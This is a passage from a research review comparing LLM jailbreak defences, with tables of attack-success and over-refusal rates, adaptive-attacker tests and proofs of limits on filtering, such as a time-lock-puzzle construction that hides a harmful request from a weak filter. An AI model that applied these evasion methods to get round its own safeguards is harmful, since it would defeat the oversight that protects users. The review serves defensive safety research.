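| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 62% | 20% | 45% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | 5.6% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 59% | 55% | 62% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Over-refusal | 5.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
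| Gemma-2-9B | Attack success | 70% | 49% | 68% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Over-refusal | 13.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% | 6.8% |

ROSE helped a great deal on Llama but hardly at all on Qwen. Attacks that hide the request inside nested fictional scenarios succeeded 15% of the time on Llama with ROSE, and 100% of the time on Qwen. A likely explanation is that ROSE compares a model with itself, which can only amplify a tendency to refuse that the model already has. A separate guard model could in principle supply that tendency where the large model lacks it, but the experiment didn't include one.

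TERM is a form of activation steering. It measures how widely the large model spreads its attention across the text. When the spread grows beyond what it was while the model was reading the prompt, TERM shrinks or reverses the changes made by one layer. Dang and colleagues object that decoding-time methods can disturb normal generation and add computation. TERM kept 94.3% of the large model's normal speed and ran faster than ROSE and Self-CD.

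TERM's advantage doesn't extend to every model. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell only from 33% to 32%. TERM also depends on its comparison with the prompt, without which it refused 78% of the harmless requests on Llama.

In *DOUBTPROBE*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize methods such as SafeDecoding on different grounds. They say these methods take their signal from the generation process, which depends on how the large model behaves, and never check whether the prompt's harmful content has lost its effect. They test RAIN, in which the large model evaluates its own partial answers and goes back if they look unsafe, and SmoothLLM, which makes several altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. They don't retest SafeDecoding.

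On Qwen2.5-72B, the average success rate over nine sets of attacks was 23.7% without a defence and 8.3% with RAIN. RAIN also refused 1.1% of harmless requests. Its effect varied widely between attacks. It cut the success rate of one automated attack from 83% to zero, but reduced the rate for DAN role-play prompts only from 42.8% to 39.7%. This fits the worry about shared mistakes, since a role-play prompt that persuades the model to comply may also distort its judgement of its own answer.

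The SmoothLLM results are hard to believe. It reduced attack success to 0.4% but refused 96.4% of harmless requests. In the SecDecoding paper, SmoothLLM gave no protection on a version of Qwen2-72B without safety training, where 92% of attacks succeeded with it and 88% without it. The models and judges differ, but results this far apart suggest that at least one setup was faulty. Yin and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 3 refused 83.4% of everyday AlpacaEval instructions, which would make it useless as a filter. Their figures for competing methods therefore call for some caution.

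### Tests against an attacker who adapts

DoubtProbe, Yin and colleagues' system, screens requests rather than steering token choices. It has a language model turn the request into a structured outline and then rebuild the request from the outline alone. If the rebuilt version lacks important content, the original request may be disguised. A separate check tests the original prompt for harmful intent, and the system blocks any request that fails either check.

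They also let attackers respond to the defence, which most papers on steering don't do. Three automated attack programs each had 100 harmful goals and could use the system's responses to improve their prompts. The programs succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of the goals. The average success rate for the fixed prompts was 3.3%.

For PAIR, fixed prompts succeeded 4.9% of the time (4 of 82), while the live attack succeeded on 10 of 100 goals. The difference could be chance, and the live test also used a different scoring rule. The 22% is more worrying. A capable adversary in 2026 could probably exceed it, because the attack programs ran on GPT-4o and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model.

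*CounterSteer* (2026) also tests its own defence with attackers who know how it works. It uses activation steering against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the large model reads. In a small test, the defence held against token strings that a program had optimised against a near-copy of it. But attackers who searched over different wordings of the injected instruction got past the defence in most of a small set of cases. A single adaptive test can therefore be very misleading, because a defence may resist one kind of attacker and fail against another.

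| System | Adaptive test | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| AlignBeam | None; Chawla and colleagues call it out of scope | Nothing yet |
| SSD | None in the main experiments | Nothing yet |
| SecDecoding | None in the main experiments | Nothing yet |
| Value-filtered decoding | None in the main experiments, which use random noise instead | Nothing yet |
| TERM | None; Dang and colleagues leave it to future work | Nothing yet |
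| *CounterSteer* | Optimised strings and reworded instructions | Held against the strings, often failed against rewording |
| DoubtProbe | Three automated attackers | 4%, 10% and 22% success |

The first four systems steer token probabilities, but the two systems with an adaptive test do not. Those tests therefore provide little evidence of how well a small guard would resist an adversary who targets it.

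A test that uses GCG or PAIR isn't necessarily adaptive. Both normally adjust the prompt to a particular model, but researchers often run them once against the undefended model and reuse the resulting prompts. This seems to have happened in the SecDecoding experiments. On Qwen2-7B, each of the other six attacks had exactly the same success rate with no defence as with a filter that rejects only garbled text. That would be very unlikely if PAIR had written new prompts for each defence.

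### Random noise and worst-case errors

Einbinder and colleagues tested value-filtered decoding with random noise, which raised some of the guard's estimates and lowered others, regardless of whether the tokens were harmful. An adversary would look for a prompt that raises the guard's estimate for exactly the tokens that lead to a harmful answer.

They also analyse errors that work against the guard. In this model, every estimate moves towards the threshold c by the same amount η:

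estimated V = V − η · sign(V − c)

Safe tokens then look less safe and unsafe tokens look safer. Under certain conditions, the expected value of the next token is higher with filtering than with reweighting by at least

2η · (1 − M − P)

Here M is the filter's chance of choosing a token whose true value is below the threshold, and P is reweighting's chance of choosing one whose true value is above it. The filter is therefore better whenever M + P is below 1. In a simulation with 50 tokens, the filter was better until η reached about 0.32. Its advantage was larger under random noise of the same size, so a test with random noise can overstate the filter's advantage against directed errors.

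The three-token example shows the limit of the guarantee. The true values are 0.2 for "Sure", 0.98 for "Sorry" and 0.7 for "The", with c at 0.5. If η is 0.1, the filter removes only "Sure". If η is 0.31, the estimates become 0.51, 0.67 and 0.39, so the filter keeps "Sure" and removes "The". It then chooses "Sure" 78% of the time, compared with 41% for reweighting at λ = 10.

The theorem doesn't cover this second case, because it requires the average estimate under the large model's own probabilities to stay below the threshold. More generally, operators can use a bound of this kind to calculate the damage from a given error, but they would need an adaptive test to measure how large an error a clever prompt could cause.

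### If a harmful answer keeps any probability

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that can trigger it. The probability of success grows with the length of the prompt. On this view, training that makes harmful answers rarer without eliminating them can't make a model safe against every prompt.

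As a simplified example, suppose the large model's text is a mixture of two sources, a harmless one with a weight of 99.9% and a harmful one with a weight of 0.1%. The model uses the prompt as evidence of which source to continue. If each added token is twice as likely under the harmful source as under the harmless one, it doubles the odds of the harmful source. The harmful source's weight rises to about 51% after 10 such tokens and 99.9% after 20.

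The example assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture and that prompts can distinguish the two sources. It also assumes that the adversary has room for the right prompt and can find it, which may be hard even when a proof shows that the prompt exists.

The argument can also apply to steering by reweighting, because multiplying a nonzero probability by a positive number never makes it zero. At λ = 2, reweighting can reduce the odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by a factor of at most 7.4. In the simplified example, three more prompt tokens would offset that, since 2³ is 8. But the guard also reads the prompt, and text that makes the large model more likely to produce harmful output may also make the guard steer more strongly against it. The theorem therefore applies to steering only if the whole system, including the guard, satisfies its assumptions.

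In an ideal case, the argument does not apply to removing tokens. A finished answer has a true value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a filter with exact values and any threshold above zero would reject the token that makes an answer certain to be unsafe. As long as some token passes at every step, no prompt could produce an unsafe answer. This property follows from Einbinder and colleagues' definitions, and reweighting has no equivalent.

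A real filter loses this protection because it relies on estimates, which the prompt can influence. The fallback in value-filtered decoding can also let through a token below the threshold. SafeDecoding and AlignBeam remove tokens too, but only at the start of the answer. After that, the large model can again choose any token, including harmful ones. Removing tokens avoids the theorem's conclusion only if it continues through the whole answer and holds for every prompt.

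### What a weaker filter cannot catch

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) also use cryptography to prove a related limit, that for some large models no filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard version uses the function

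f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes and r is a random number. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the result quickly. Cryptographers assume that everyone else needs about t squarings, one after another, and that extra processors don't help. In the proof, the solution unlocks a harmful request concealed in an innocent-looking prompt. The large model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, and it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

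The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles of this kind exist.
- The filter is much faster than the large model.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough to conceal a message.
- The filter can't see inside the large model while it runs.
- The large model knows how to find and solve the puzzle.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but they point out that security flaws that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. They also prove stronger results for a large model that shares a secret key with the adversary or publishes its own key. These results hold even against much slower filters.

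The assumption about speed fits small guards well, since a 1-billion-parameter guard does far less computation than a 70-billion-parameter model. If such a guard can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, its signal for the first token can't reliably distinguish them either. Making the guard refuse both kinds wouldn't help, because the theorem requires the filter to let harmless prompts through.

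The theorem about prompts doesn't rule out steering later tokens. Once the large model in the proof has solved the puzzle, it answers the concealed request as it would any other, and that answer is visible to a guard that keeps reading. This is another argument against steering only the opening. The theorem also doesn't cover guards that read the large model's hidden state, like the one in value-filtered decoding, because they have the internal access that the theorem assumes a filter lacks.

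A further theorem covers filters that check finished answers, including filters that use more computation than the large model. It assumes that the harm is concealed so well that no efficient program can detect it. That might be true of a complex business plan with a hidden harmful effect, but not of plain instructions for making a weapon. Under another theorem, a concealed request can survive a filter that rewrites the prompt if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text, could survive the same changes. Neither theorem directly covers a guard that changes token probabilities, though the first would apply if the guard had to judge harm concealed in this way.

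### Combining steering, classifiers and training

The main argument for combining refusal training, steering and a classifier is that none of them stops every attack. Refusal training gives the large model some resistance even when the small guard misses the danger. If that training fails, steering can still change the opening of the answer, and a classifier can check the text that follows. The combination helps most when the methods fail on different prompts.

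The best evidence from human attackers comes from Anthropic, which added a prompt classifier and then an answer classifier to a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Each addition cut the share of harmful answers, though neither classifier steered the model's token choices.

Yin and colleagues measured the value of combining two different checks by testing the parts of DoubtProbe separately.

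| Version | All attacks | DAN role-play prompts | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline check only | 10.8% | 42.3% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Intent check only | 6.0% | 32.6% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both rules in one check | 4.8% | 32.1% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Two separate checks | 3.3% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The outline check was much better on code, and the intent check was better on role-play. Keeping them separate also worked better than merging them, although both used the same underlying model.

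But combining the checks can't fully explain the role-play result. Without a defence, about 167 of the 390 prompts succeeded. Alone, the outline check stopped about 2 of those and the intent check about 40, so together they should have stopped at most 42. Going by the paper's figures, they stopped about 70. The model's answers or the checks' verdicts must have varied between runs, which makes the benefit of combining the checks look larger than it was.

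The evidence for adding steering to a trained model is mixed. SecDecoding made the normal, safety-trained Qwen2-72B safer, but AlignBeam made two safety-trained Llama models less safe on disguised requests.

Adding a judge to steering did not make AlignBeam safer. Accuracy on HarmBench-Contextual was 6.5 percentage points higher without the judge. The judge was the same Qwen model as the guard, so it was unlikely to catch what the guard had missed.

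Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with Llama Guard on the same large model rather than combining them, but their figures give a rough idea of how the pair might perform together. Llama Guard's prompt filter missed only three HarmBench-Standard requests. Adding AlignBeam could therefore prevent at most three failures there, but it could raise refusals on the difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard from 34.5% to as much as 57%. Steering adds little to a good filter on plain harmful requests, but it could help more on disguised prompts that get past the filter, provided the steering guard can recognise them.
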